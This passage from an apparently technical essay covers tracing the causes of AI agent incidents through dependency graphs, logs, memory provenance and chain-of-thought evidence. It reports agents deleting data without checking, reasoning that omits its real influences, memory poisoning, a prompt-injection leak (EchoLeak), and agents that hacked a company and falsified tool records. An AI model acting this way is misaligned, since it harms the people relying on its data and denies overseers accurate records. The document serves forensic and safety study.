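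The test also corrects only one step at a time. In the archive case, correcting only the wiki page or only the note would have left the other to support the deletion, so the test could pass over both and select the step where the agent inferred S. *EDGE* (2026) models how earlier errors make later ones more likely instead of searching for a single decisive error. Hitting sets handle the archive case more directly because they can contain two statements that must be removed together.

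### Grounds for picking a culprit

If F is fixed and the write record has narrowed the suspect premises to D1, investigators have no choice left to make. They will often have less evidence than this. For example, F might be a hurried report from an engineer who looked for another copy and found none. If F is open to doubt and nobody has found the write record, the candidates are {F} and {M1, D1}.

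Reiter considered single-fault diagnoses more likely than multiple-fault ones because components normally fail independently. Here, that preference would lead us to blame F, which is true. The page and the note are both wrong, and their errors are not independent because one is a copy of the other.

Whether the investigator should suspect the wiki page or F depends on how reliable each source is and whether the note was copied from the page. Suppose one wiki claim in ten is wrong, and one report like F in a hundred. If the investigator treats the page and the note as independent and equally reliable, the probability that both are wrong and F is right is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The probability that only F is wrong is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0081, so the odds are almost even. If the note is an exact copy of the page, these probabilities become 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 and 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, so the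 error is eleven times as likely to be in the page as in F.

The graph supplies the dependence between the page and the note, but not the one-in-ten figure. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) similarly combined an ATMS with failure probabilities, and its program needed a probability for each component. A manufacturer may have failure rates for its transistors, but few companies know how often their wiki pages are wrong, and an average over the whole wiki might be a poor guide to one neglected page.

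*Age.* Age alone is not enough to identify the faulty statement. The standing instruction may be older than the page but is correct, while the note is newer than the page and contains the same mistake. Dates put statements in order, but someone still has to judge how quickly a given kind of statement goes stale. The page might even have been right when its author wrote it, if orders-archive was once a scratch bucket. *PACMI* (2026), which applies truth maintenance to agents' memories, keeps superseded records because they remain the correct answers to questions about the past.

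One criterion for choosing among the premises is who could have corrected them. The page may have had an owner who should have updated it. Someone else decided that the agent could save notes without their sources, and someone gave it permission to delete buckets without asking. The dependency graph doesn't record these people, what they knew, or what their jobs required. *DeFA* (2026), another method for finding the step where an agent went wrong, includes a similar criterion. A language model judges whether a correct alternative was feasible at each suspect step, a judgement that the dependency graph informs but doesn't determine. If several steps qualify, the model compares how directly each explains the failure.

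*Least disturbance to other beliefs.* Logicians who study belief revision recommend losing as little information as possible and giving up the least important beliefs first. A program could apparently count the lost beliefs from the graph alone, although Shapiro knew of no truth maintenance system in 1998 that chose culprits this way. The count depends on how the investigator divided the text into nodes. If the wiki page is one node and supports claims about forty buckets, withdrawing it removes forty beliefs, and giving up F seems to lose less. If each line has its own node, withdrawing the line about orders-archive loses very little. The criterion also favors keeping a page that many other beliefs rest on, even though an investigator would especially want to find such a page if it were false.

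Choosing by importance instead of by counting requires a ranking of the beliefs. Shapiro describes one system that accepted a partial ranking from its user. Nearly three decades later, Almeida and Casals (2026) find in *From Doyle to AGM* that the theory still requires such preferences and gives limited guidance on how to obtain them.

### Whether the choice makes the trace pointless

Building the graph is useful even if the final choice always rests on a judgement from outside it. People make these judgements anyway, and without the graph they would make them about the wrong things. For example, someone who mistook the page and the note for independent sources might well doubt F.

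Other people can also vary a judgement once it is explicit. In the calculation above, with the note as an exact copy, the page remains more likely to be responsible unless wiki claims are wrong less than one time in a hundred. Two investigators who disagree about whether the rate is one in five or one in fifty therefore don't need to settle it. Where the answer does change, they know which number to argue about or which record to look for. De Kleer and Williams's program similarly chose the next measurement that would leave the least uncertainty on average. By that standard, the note's write record would have been well worth finding early.

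Error rates can't settle some choices, such as whether to lower the agent's permissions, change the standing instruction or fix the wiki, because these depend on how the company wants to work. *BLADE* (2026), which draws on Reiter and Doyle to analyze failures among language-model agents, treats its graph of blame as evidence open to revision and leaves the choice of the decisive error to a separate step. It seems right to treat a list of hitting sets the same way.

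Missing links in the graph are a bigger worry than disputes over the ranking. *AutoResearch* (Kumar, Lagun and colleagues, 2026) describes a ledger that tracks which sets of evidence support each claim in an automated research project. These sets correspond to ATMS labels. In tests on synthetic projects, programs modeled on Doyle's and de Kleer's systems correctly identified the effects of all 3,600 revisions, relative to the links they had. But when the researchers deleted 5 per cent of the true links from their own ledger's graph, 17.2 per cent of the statements that should have lost their support stayed in place. Adding false links also caused errors, because each one could give an invalid claim a second route of support.

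## Building the dependency graph from an agent's records

Doyle's and de Kleer's systems never had to search for links, because the problem solver supplied a justification whenever it drew a conclusion. A language model doesn't do this, but the software around it saves some of its inputs and outputs, mostly so that the agent can resume a conversation or an engineer can fix a bug. An investigator has to build the graph from these files afterwards, inferring the links they don't record.

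| Part of a TMS | What an agent leaves behind | Exact match or guess |
|---|---|---|
| Node | A tool result, retrieved page, memory entry or model reply | Exact for the whole record; a guess once someone divides it into separate statements |
| Justification of a tool result | The identifier that the result shares with its tool call | Exact |
| Justification of an action | The context the model had when it requested the action | Exact about what was available, if the software kept the context; a guess about what the model used |
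| Justification of a conclusion | A memory entry or page that resembles the conclusion | A guess |
| Justification of a memory entry | The write record, a log of what the entry came from | Exact if it names the source; otherwise a guess |
| Premise | A record that the trace cannot follow further back, such as a user's message | Exact only if no earlier record is missing |
| Assumption | A record that the investigator decides to doubt | The investigator's choice |
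| Contradiction | A conflict between the agent's conclusion and a fact found after the harm | The investigator has to declare it |

In the archive case, the investigator can link the disk reading (T1) exactly to its request because both carry the same identifier. The match shows that the figure of 94 per cent came from that morning's query and not an earlier one, but it doesn't show that the reading was correct.

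The evidence for a link from the memory entry (M1) to the conclusion that the bucket was scratch (S) is much weaker. The entry came before the conclusion and has the same content, but we would expect the same records whether the model relied on the entry or ignored it and relied on the wiki page (D1).

Doyle's out-lists have almost no counterpart in an agent's records, which show what the agent read but not what unread information would have changed its conclusion. The closest equivalent is a search that found nothing. If the agent had searched the wiki for other mentions of orders-archive and got no results, the log would record an absence that the model could have relied on. A complete log with no such search shows that the agent never checked, but the failure to check is not a justification for anything.

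### What examiners recovered from OpenClaw

Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, tested how much an examiner can recover from a real agent's disk. They chose OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines and message through apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. It can run commands, control a browser and send email, and it keeps notes between sessions.

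Gruber and Hilgert read the source code to see where the program might store data. They then installed version 2026.2.2-3 on a virtual machine and performed one action at a time, saving an image of the whole disk after each. A script compared each image with the previous one and listed the files that had appeared, disappeared, or changed in name, content or timestamp. After filtering out the operating system's background activity, they opened the remaining files and compared them with what they had typed in. Other examiners can use the resulting catalogue of files without repeating the experiment.

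Nearly all of OpenClaw's records were in one hidden folder in the user's home directory. The session transcript contained the most information. It was a file with one entry per line, recording messages, tool calls, results and whatever reasoning text the model's provider returned. Deleting a session only renamed its transcript. OpenClaw kept its running logs in a temporary folder and deleted those more than 24 hours old.

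Gruber and Hilgert sort the evidence into five kinds, which also fit the archive case:

| Kind of evidence | Where OpenClaw keeps it | What it could hold in the archive case |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | Reasoning text in the transcript | A line concluding that the bucket is scratch, if the provider returned one |
| Identity and configuration | Settings, their backups, and instruction files | The standing instruction (P1) and the permission to delete |
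| Knowledge and recall | Memory files and a search index over them | The memory entry (M1) |
| Communication | Messages, attachments and channel settings | Anything staff wrote to the agent that morning |
| Actions and effects | Tool calls and results, and logs of scheduled tasks | The disk reading (T1), the search that returned the page (D1), and the deletion (A) |

The scheme was tested on published lists of artifacts from two other systems, Microsoft's AutoGen framework and the ChatGPT mobile app. Every AI-specific artifact fitted one of the five kinds. The AutoGen list had nothing under reasoning or actions, partly because the earlier researchers had not treated these as categories of evidence. The scheme is therefore useful as a checklist, but a dependency graph also needs links between records, which the scheme does not provide.

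To find the links, Gruber and Hilgert trace each significant action backwards through the transcript, checking whether the reasoning text cited a user's message, a memory entry, a scheduled trigger or the model's own earlier reasoning. In the archive case, the investigator would start at the call that deleted the bucket, whose paired result confirms that the deletion succeeded. A sentence stating that orders-archive is scratch may appear just before that call. The results that brought in the memory entry, the wiki page and the disk reading are further back, each paired with the call that requested it. The standing instruction is in the configuration files.

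When OpenClaw hands work to a subordinate agent, the subordinate's transcript labels the instructions it received as coming from a user, although the main agent wrote them. An investigator who stopped at that transcript would attribute the main agent's decision to a person. Other files record which session started the subordinate, so the investigator can continue into the main agent's transcript.

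Gruber and Hilgert call this stage interpretation because it recovers no new evidence. They would classify each action as directly instructed, derived from an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent, or indeterminate. The archive deletion was probably derived from an ambiguous instruction, since P1 told the agent to clear scratch buckets but didn't name any.

### The context that nobody saved

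The version of OpenClaw studied did not permanently store the exact context it assembled for each call. The transcript held the conversation but not the instructions, memory files and tool descriptions that the software had added. An index listed the names and lengths of the inserted files but not their text, and it could be missing or describe only the latest state.

The memory files may also have changed before anyone examined them. Suppose the storage agent kept running after the deletion and, once staff complained, corrected its note to "orders-archive holds customer orders". The investigator would find an accurate note and have no reason to suspect it. The transcript records each time the agent reads or edits a file with a tool, so the investigator can often rebuild earlier versions. But it would not show a correction that an employee made in a text editor.

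Whether anyone can recover a note also depends on how it entered the context. If the agent opens a memory file with a tool, the text it reads appears in the transcript as a tool result. OpenClaw inserts one curated memory file into the context automatically, and that text is not in the transcript unless the agent also handled the file with a tool. A false sentence in that file could therefore be unrecoverable.

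OpenClaw's *Trajectory bundles* describes a recorder, on by default, whose events include the compiled context and the submitted prompt. The recorder stops capturing when its file reaches 10 MiB, and routine maintenance deletes the recording along with its session. Because of the size limit, the recording of a long session can omit the end, which may well be where the harm occurred.

Even a complete record of the inputs would not show that the agent had to act as it did. When Gruber and Hilgert repeated actions under conditions they had fixed as far as they could, the traces still differed. For example, a request for a reminder might produce either a scheduled task or an edit to a text file of periodic duties.

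### Which records to keep

A company can decide in advance what its agents will record. This table lists the most useful records first, though the order depends on the agent.

| Record | Question about the archive that needs it |
|---|---|
| The full context of each call, or a hash that retrieves it | Were both the page and the note in the context when the model requested the deletion, and did the context also contain a warning? |
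| Identifiers and versions of retrieved items | Which version of the wiki page did the agent read? |
| Retrieval scores | Did the search find a newer page about the bucket but rank it too low to include? |
| Write records | Did the note come from the wiki page? |
| The model and its settings | Which model drew the conclusion, and under what settings could someone run it again? |
| Tool calls with their results | Did the agent look inside the bucket before deleting it? |

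The software can keep the full context of every call without saving the same text repeatedly. It can store each page, note or message once under its hash, and record for each call only the list of hashes, in order. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and in practice any change to the text produces a different one. If a session has 200 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens to the context, full copies would take 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 20.1 million tokens, whereas storing each piece once takes 200,000, plus the lists. A hash can't be turned back into text, so the context can be recovered only while the stored copies exist.

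Versions matter because someone might correct a source, such as a wiki page, after the incident but before the investigator opens it. With a version number, the investigator can find the text the agent read in the wiki's history. A hash of that text would also work, since the investigator could hash each old version until one matched.

Search software ranks its results by a number called a retrieval score. The log should include a few results that scored slightly too low for the agent to load, because they help to distinguish a fault in the wiki from a fault in the search. If someone had already published a correct page, but the search ranked it sixth and the agent loaded only five, rewriting the old page would not fix the ranking.

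The log needs to include the model's exact version and its settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. Staff may replace the model between the incident and the investigation, and a test on the new model might not reproduce the old one's behavior.

Tool calls come last only because later contexts repeat most of them. The final call is an exception, because if the agent stopped after deleting the bucket, no later context would include the deletion or its result. If the software doesn't keep contexts, tool calls become the most useful record. For the storage agent, which acts on its own notes, the write record is more useful than the retrieval scores.

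### How one source comes to look like two

In a graph built from an agent's records, any item where the trace stops counts as a premise. Without a write record, the trace stops at M1, so the copy appears as a second premise beside D1, and nothing in the graph shows that a link is missing. Each further copy without a recorded source adds another premise, so if three more agents had copied the page into their own notes, one person's outdated line would appear to have five independent sources.

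*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agents record evidence, recommends storing this information when the agent writes the entry. The record should include the type of source, the time, the agent that wrote the entry, the supporting evidence, how the agent transformed that evidence, a confidence level and any later updates. Without the source and the transformation, anyone checking the entry later can examine only its wording. The survey also recommends distinguishing between raw observations, extracted facts, inferences and revisions. M1 would be an extracted fact if the page described the bucket as scratch, and an inference if the agent had guessed this from the bucket's name.

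In *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026), each memory entry records its writer, a hash of the data it descends from, a hash of the context at the time of writing, and a list of the earlier entries that influenced it. Ouyang and Hou designed this format to counter attackers who plant false text for an agent to summarise and store. A digital signature alone doesn't help there, because the agent really did write the summary. The same problem arises when an agent honestly copies an outdated wiki page, because a record that names only the agent as writer doesn't identify the wiki as the source.

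Suppose M1 had such a record, nobody had edited the page between the two readings, and the software had hashed the same text each time. The hash of M1's source would then match the hash of the page the agent read that morning, and the investigator could join the two routes by comparing the two hashes. Changing even a comma would change the hash, so the record should also include the page's identifier and version. The write record's links to earlier memory entries are less certain, because Ouyang and Hou weight each one with an algorithm that estimates influence.

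Some commercial products already keep part of a write record. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* describes a history in which every change to an entry adds a version naming the session, user, service account or key responsible. The versions remain after someone deletes the entry, at least for a set retention period. For M1, the history would identify the session in which the agent wrote the note, and the investigator could then check that session's transcript for what the agent had read just before. This narrows the search considerably, but the investigator would still have to infer which source led to the note, which is harder if the agent had read several pages about storage. Someone may also have deleted the session, leaving only its identifier in the history.

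When no write record exists, an investigator can look for weaker signs of copying between the page and the note. A shared misspelling would be fairly strong evidence, and identical wording somewhat weaker. Neither shows which was copied from the other, or rules out that both took the claim from a third document.

### What belongs in an incident report

A dependency graph covers statements and actions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a wider framework, drawing on methods for studying accidents in aviation and other industries. It divides causes into three groups. System factors are features of the agent that stay the same across uses, such as its training, standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors are the task, tools and information available in a particular use. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent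 observed, understood, decided or acted. The paper applies these terms to observable behavior, without assuming that the agent has a human-like mind.

In the archive case, the outdated page is a contextual factor. So is the agent's permission to delete any bucket, if its task did not require that much access. Software that lets the agent save notes without a source is a system factor. The conclusion S is an error of understanding, because the agent drew it from misleading information. Deleting the bucket without first listing its contents might count as an error of decision. A trace from S and F would reach the page and the note, but not the permission, so a report containing only the trace would omit a cause that the company could easily remove.

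Ezell and colleagues distinguish what a report should contain from what a company should keep for investigators who ask. The report should identify the exact model and system version, any non-sensitive settings, and each tool with its version, the actions it allows and the access it requires. It should link to public documentation as it stood at the time of the incident. It could also include activity logs with the sensitive parts removed. The company should keep complete inputs and outputs for the model and every other component, a log of changes to the system, and details of each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it.

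The last item matters because the contradiction in the archive case depends on F, the fact that the bucket held the only copy of the orders. A list of the bucket's contents from before the deletion would show that the orders were there. Without it, that part of F rests on somebody's memory. Finding out whether another copy existed would also require searching the company's other storage.

Ezell and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, as an example of a report with too little information. A malicious email with hidden instructions could lead Copilot to reveal confidential data. From public information, they could not determine whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's requests or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. They wanted the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate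 prompts, the outputs and the reasoning text, though reasoning text may not reflect how the model reached its output. Their framework had not closed this gap by July 2026, when *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still described incident analysis in AI safety as nascent.

### Completeness against privacy and cost

Keeping complete logs also creates a second copy of the company's sensitive data, which thieves can steal and courts can demand. A storage agent's contexts might contain customers' names, passwords pasted into a wiki, and employees' messages. OpenClaw's exporter removes credentials and local file paths, but according to its documentation, the removal is imperfect and users should review a bundle before sharing it.

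Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period if an investigation needs more time. They would keep logs longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, for example when an agent can spend a user's money. They report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, but stored none for some approved customers under agreements with them. A company that runs an agent can still keep its own copies.

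A fixed 30-day retention period suits an incident that someone notices quickly and whose causes all lie in one session. But if the storage agent wrote M1 to memory six weeks before the deletion, the transcript that would show where the note came from is already gone, while the note is still in use. It would make more sense to keep a write record for as long as its entry, or anything derived from that entry, can still affect the agent. Such a record is small, and if it holds only identifiers, versions and hashes, it exposes much less than a transcript does.

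A hash can, however, reveal what a short note says. Someone who suspects that the note contains a particular phone number can hash possible versions of the note until one matches. When a user redacts an old version in Anthropic's memory history, the system blanks the hash along with the text, which prevents this kind of guessing. The investigator can still see that an entry changed and when, but can no longer check a suspected source against the redacted version.

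The company could keep the full context of every call for a few weeks and the contexts of selected calls for longer. Calls that request something irreversible, such as deleting a bucket, are the obvious choice because software can recognise them by the name of the tool. Keeping their contexts longer would have preserved the page and the note exactly as the model received them on the morning of the deletion. It would miss harm that builds up through many harmless-looking calls, so the company would still need the general retention period.

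## The missing step: what the model did with its inputs

A TMS records a justification for each conclusion, but a language model call leaves only its whole context and its output. Neither shows which parts of the context the output depended on. An investigator could treat every item in the context as a reason, but the backward trace would then return almost everything the agent had read.

Suppose an agent makes five calls in a row, each with 40 items in its context, with the previous call's output as one of the items in every call after the first. A trace from the fifth output reaches 40 records in the first call and 39 in each of the other four, for a total of 196. If each call relied on only three items, including the previous output where there was one, the trace should return 11 records. It returns the other 185 only because they were in the context. Memory entries make this worse, because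 each one is the output of an earlier call with its own context. If all 40 items in every context had been produced that way, a trace five levels deep would have 40⁵ routes, about 102 million, although many would end at the same records.

The graph would also be wrong about what could have prevented the harm. A conclusion needs every belief on its in-list, so an investigator who puts the whole context there treats alternative reasons as if all of them were required. In the archive case, the deletion would have a single environment containing the standing instruction (P1), the disk reading (T1), the wiki page (D1), the memory entry (M1) and everything else in the context. Each item alone would be a minimal hitting set. The graph would therefore imply that correcting only the wiki page would have saved the orders, which is false because the memory entry was enough without it.

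Investigators therefore look for a substitute for the missing justification, such as the model's written reasoning, the agent's later explanation, or wording that an input shares with the action. These take less work to obtain than attribution scores or replay, and people often quote them first after an incident.

### Reasoning written before the action

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. The storage agent might have written, "The wiki and my notes both list orders-archive as scratch." Researchers test whether such text can serve as a justification by adding a misleading hint to a question and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it.

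*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six types of hint. One type attributed a wrong answer to a professor, and another presented it as leaked information. In 10,506 of about 35,000 responses, the model chose the wrong answer the hint pointed to. Young then searched the reasoning and the visible answer separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

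| Where the words appeared | Share of the 10,506 cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4 per cent |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4 per cent |
| Answer only | 0.5 per cent |
| Neither | 11.8 per cent |

A company that kept only its agents' visible replies would lose most of this evidence. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned the hint in none of its 819 answers but in 93 per cent of its reasoning texts. The type of hint mattered too. The answer and the reasoning both left out the hint in only 2.4 per cent of cases when it was a professor's opinion, but in about 38 per cent when it was a visual pattern in the questions.

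Older figures are lower. Young reports that in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, reasoning models acknowledged some types of hint as little as 25 per cent of the time. The difference may not mean that models have improved, because the result depends heavily on how researchers measure it. *Lie to Me* (2026), a companion study of the same 12 models, used a language model as the judge and ranked the professor hint as the least faithfully reported of the six, but Young's keyword search on the same data ranked it as the most openly acknowledged.

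The 11.8 per cent could be too high or too low. A keyword search misses paraphrases, but it also counts words like "source" and "pattern" when the model used them for something else. Young also counted every response that matched the hint's wrong answer, whether or not the model would have given that answer without the hint. Some of those responses were probably ordinary mistakes, in which the model had no influence from the hint to report.

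*The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to an agent with a false memory. The researchers planted documents that read like company policy in a memory shared by three agents. The documents led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers in reports that should have left them out. In 59 of 65 cases, the agent cited the planted document in its reasoning as its authority. In the other six, it complied without mentioning the document. These figures come from one fairly small model, and we would expect a model to cite a policy. A bucket's name could influence an agent without the agent ever giving it as a reason in its reasoning.

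The value of an omission as evidence depends on these rates. Suppose an investigator initially gives a page a 50 per cent chance of having influenced the deletion, and the model's reasoning mentions 10 per cent of the pages that had no influence. If the reasoning mentions 88 per cent of the pages that did have an influence, a page it omits still has a 12 per cent chance of having been influential. If it mentions only 25 per cent of them, the chance is 45 per cent, and the omission is almost worthless as evidence.

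A mention isn't conclusive either. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats reasoning as faithful only if the information in the prompt reaches the answer through the reasoning text. A model might instead answer directly from the prompt and write a plausible argument alongside. Young cites two studies from 2026. One found that models often commit to an answer early, and the other found that text in roughly the last 15 to 30 per cent of the reasoning has less and less effect on the answer. The sentence just before a deletion request, which a report would naturally quote, may therefore have had little effect on the deletion.

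Even if the storage agent's sentence about the wiki and its notes was accurate, it doesn't show whether either source alone would have been enough. An agent's reasoning can also be accurate and harmless while the fault lies elsewhere. *SEABench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that modify themselves, notes that a stored tool or skill may contain a flaw that appears only when the agent uses it. For example, an agent might correctly decide to clear temporary files and then run an old script that also deletes archives.

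In many cases the investigator can't read the model's original reasoning. Some providers return only a summary, which is itself model output and can omit the clause that named the wiki page. Some return the reasoning encrypted, so that the customer's software can send it back with the next call but the customer can't read it. The encrypted text is useful as evidence only if the customer stores it and the provider is willing to decrypt it.

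### When written reasoning is good evidence

The hint experiments may make reasoning text look less useful than it is. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in a June progress report that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. Part of its evidence was that none of the companies' most capable models had an architecture that allowed long chains of serial reasoning without writing them down. METR also considered how the models performed on four benchmarks without reasoning, and companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Such training could give an investigator text that reads well but has less to do with what the model did.

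These findings are compatible with Young's, because a model can copy an answer from a hint in one step, without writing anything down. The agent in the archive case also needed only one step, from a note listing the bucket as scratch to the conclusion that it was scratch, so it didn't need to write anything down either. METR's argument would apply much better to an agent that had compared months of access logs, worked out which services still used each bucket, and concluded that nobody needed this one. Such an agent would probably have had to write down intermediate results, which the investigator could check against the logs.

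Reasoning text is therefore most useful when the agent couldn't have done the task without it, the investigator has the original wording, and other records can confirm what the agent wrote. If the storage agent wrote that it had found the bucket on the wiki, the transcript should contain the search and the page. Finding them makes the page a much more likely cause of the deletion than the other items in the context, though it doesn't prove that the page was the cause.

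### Explanations given afterwards

After the PocketOS deletion on 24 April 2026, the founder asked the agent why it had done it. Live Science quoted the reply in its headline, *'I violated every principle I was given'*, and described it as a confession. A language model answers such a question with a new call, using whatever part of the transcript the software kept in its context. It has no record of the calculation that produced the deletion request, so the word "confession" misleadingly suggests that it remembers the act. If the software has removed the earlier reasoning text, the agent has less to go on than an investigator with the full log.

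Investigators can still check parts of an agent's explanation. They can use a transcript to confirm that the PocketOS agent ran no check before the deletion, but not that it guessed, as it said it had, instead of relying on a misleading file. Without knowing which happened, they can't tell whether there is a file to correct.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* that an agent's explanation can be fluent without naming any memory entry or document. Asking why the agent acted can prompt a story, or an apology if the question mentions broken rules. An investigator could learn more by asking a narrower question, such as which records in the context describe orders-archive as scratch. The agent would then answer with records that anyone can check, possibly including a note the investigator had overlooked.

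The investigator can also test whether an explanation contains anything beyond the transcript by giving the same transcript to a different model and asking why the agent acted as it did. If the second model gives the same explanation, the agent's answer may be correct, but the investigator has no reason to think it draws on anything other than the transcript. It also helps to ask the original agent several times in fresh copies of the session, since an explanation that changes each time is a poor basis for editing the company's memory store.

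### Wording shared by an input and the action

An investigator can also search the context for the parameters of the tool call, such as the name of the bucket to delete. *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark on false and malicious agent memories, describes a failure in which an agent uses remembered content in an action or one of its parameters, such as a recipient, without validating it sufficiently. If an agent sends a payment to a 20-digit account number that appears in only one memory entry, the number almost certainly came from that entry.

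The archive case is less favorable. Suppose the context also contained a plain list of the company's buckets.

| Input | Text shared with the deletion request | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instruction, P1 | None | The order to clear scratch buckets |
| Disk reading, T1 | None | The condition that triggered the order |
| Wiki page, D1 | orders-archive | The name, and the claim that the bucket is scratch |
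| Memory entry, M1 | orders-archive | The name, and the same claim |
| List of buckets | orders-archive | The name only |

A search for the name misses P1 and T1, both of which were necessary for the deletion, and returns a list that doesn't indicate whether the bucket is scratch. It also can't distinguish between the page and the note. Overlap shows where a parameter could have come from, but not why the agent chose that action.

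Ahad and colleagues' experiment suggests how much an exact search can miss. They measured how often the agents' reports contained the prohibited identifiers, first by searching for the exact field names and then by using a language model as judge. The search found them in about 19 per cent of reports and the judge in about 88 per cent, because many reports included the information under other names. Some of the planted documents never named the field at all, and in half of those cases the agent worked out from general language which field to include, so there was no shared wording to find. The judge may have made mistakes, but they would have to be very frequent to explain a gap that large.

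### Causes that no stored record contains

All these substitutes are ways of choosing among the items in the context, and sometimes the cause isn't there. Perhaps the storage agent would have deleted orders-archive even without the page or the note, because buckets with "archive" in their names usually held spare copies in its training data. The belief that such buckets hold spare copies would be in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a TMS would have no node for it. With no file to correct, the company could only counteract the belief, for example by instructing the agent to look for a second copy before deleting anything.

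In other incidents, the stored statement is true. *MemSecBench* lists failures in which an agent applies a rule outside the conditions it was meant for, or attaches a memory to the wrong object because two names are similar. If the note had correctly listed orders-archive-test as scratch and the agent had applied it to orders-archive, every record in the trace would be accurate. An investigator looking for a false premise would find none and might wrongly conclude that the note played no part in the deletion.

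Wording can also matter, because a language model, unlike a TMS, has only the text to work from. D1 could be summarized as "orders-archive is scratch" or as "an old wiki page lists orders-archive as scratch", and the second seems more likely to make an agent check. A statement's position in a long context may have a similar effect. A graph whose nodes are statements doesn't capture wording or position, so the investigator should keep the original text and its place in the context beside each node.

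The software around the model can also change what the model does. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a case in which an automatic safety feature switched the session to a different model before the deletion, and the switch may have contributed to it. That switch would not appear in any document or memory entry. Some of the variation between runs, which Gruber and Hilgert also saw in OpenClaw, may be chance. For example, the storage agent might have checked the bucket first on nine mornings out of ten.

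### When a false memory looks like a faulty model

If a company can't find a cause in its records, it may decide that the model itself is at fault. In an October 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues warn that people can mistake poisoned shared memory for a misaligned model, one that behaves badly because of its training. They cite Ahad and colleagues, who tested three existing methods for finding the cause of a failure from an agent's logs on 64 cases in which a planted document had caused the harm. One method attributed the harm to the model in all 64 cases, another classified the role of memory as ambiguous in all 64, and the third attributed 32 cases to memory and 32 to the model.

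The result is limited because memory was the correct answer in every case, so the experiment can't show how often the same methods would wrongly attribute a fault in the model to memory. The methods also come from Who&When, where the task was to find which agent in a team had failed and at which step, rather than to choose between a model and its memory. A method that gives the same answer 64 times is probably not using the evidence in each case.

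Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that an auditor who sees only the model and its session logs cannot tell whether the cause was a poisoned memory or a misaligned model. For any series of logs from an agent with a poisoned memory, they argue, a misaligned agent with a clean memory could have produced an identical series. The proof assumes that nothing in the logs distinguishes the planted document from a genuine policy, but a write record naming an outside uploader would. Even without such a record, the agent cited the document in its reasoning in most of their cases, so an investigator would have known where to look.

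If the retailer blamed the model for the deletion and switched to another, the new model would still find the false note, M1, in the memory directory and might delete the next bucket mislabelled on the old page.

An investigator can also make the opposite mistake and consider a case solved once the planted document is found. In three of the 25 attack scenarios that Ahad and colleagues used to test their method, the harm continued after they removed the planted document. They attribute this to the model, which kept producing patient identifiers from clinical vocabulary that had built up in the memory.

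It may be a mistake to insist on one answer, because the note in the archive case was false and the model also acted on it without checking it, even though it had no source. Chen and colleagues recommend identifying the step at which a piece of information changed its role, instead of assigning the whole incident to a single category. D1 began as one person's description of a bucket and became an unsourced note in the agent's memory, which the agent later treated as sufficient reason to delete something permanently. Each of those changes suggests a different repair.

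### What METR could and could not establish

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows what remains uncertain even with unusually good records. It covers a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the original reasoning text and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

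The investigators could reconstruct links between runs by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. They took a random sample of 100 messages, looked for the action that produced each one, and concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. But most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and about 7 per cent contained falsified tool records. The falsified records they found were small and obvious, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them.

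The reasoning was hard to analyze. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One agent sorted the motives expressed in 100 transcripts, but most transcripts received several labels, the two most common primary motives were often hard to tell apart, and the investigators had no time to inspect the results carefully. They were also unsure what some passages meant. Outside readers can see less of the original reasoning, because OpenAI limited the published report to thirty verbatim excerpts and the others are paraphrased.

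METR also could not ask the main model involved for an explanation or rerun it with different inputs, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access either. The investigation did not cover how the behavior had arisen in training, so any cause in the weights remained unexamined.

The Decoder reports that METR had already called for investigations to cover how an agent's motives arose from its training and deployment. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data for this purpose. If the retailer in the archive case rents its model from a provider, it would have no access to the training data and could run the model only until the provider withdrew it.

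## Narrowing the suspects from the record alone

A company may have complete logs of an incident but be unable to rerun the agent because the provider has withdrawn the model. Even if the model is available, rerunning a long task once for every item in the context could take weeks. Researchers have therefore built methods that rank the recorded steps and texts by how likely they are to have led to an action. The ranking shortens a trace that would otherwise include almost everything the agent had read. Some methods use a language model to search the log for a faulty step. Others feed the recorded text back into a model, without letting it call any tools, and measure how strongly the text points to the recorded action.

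### Searching a graph for the faulty operation

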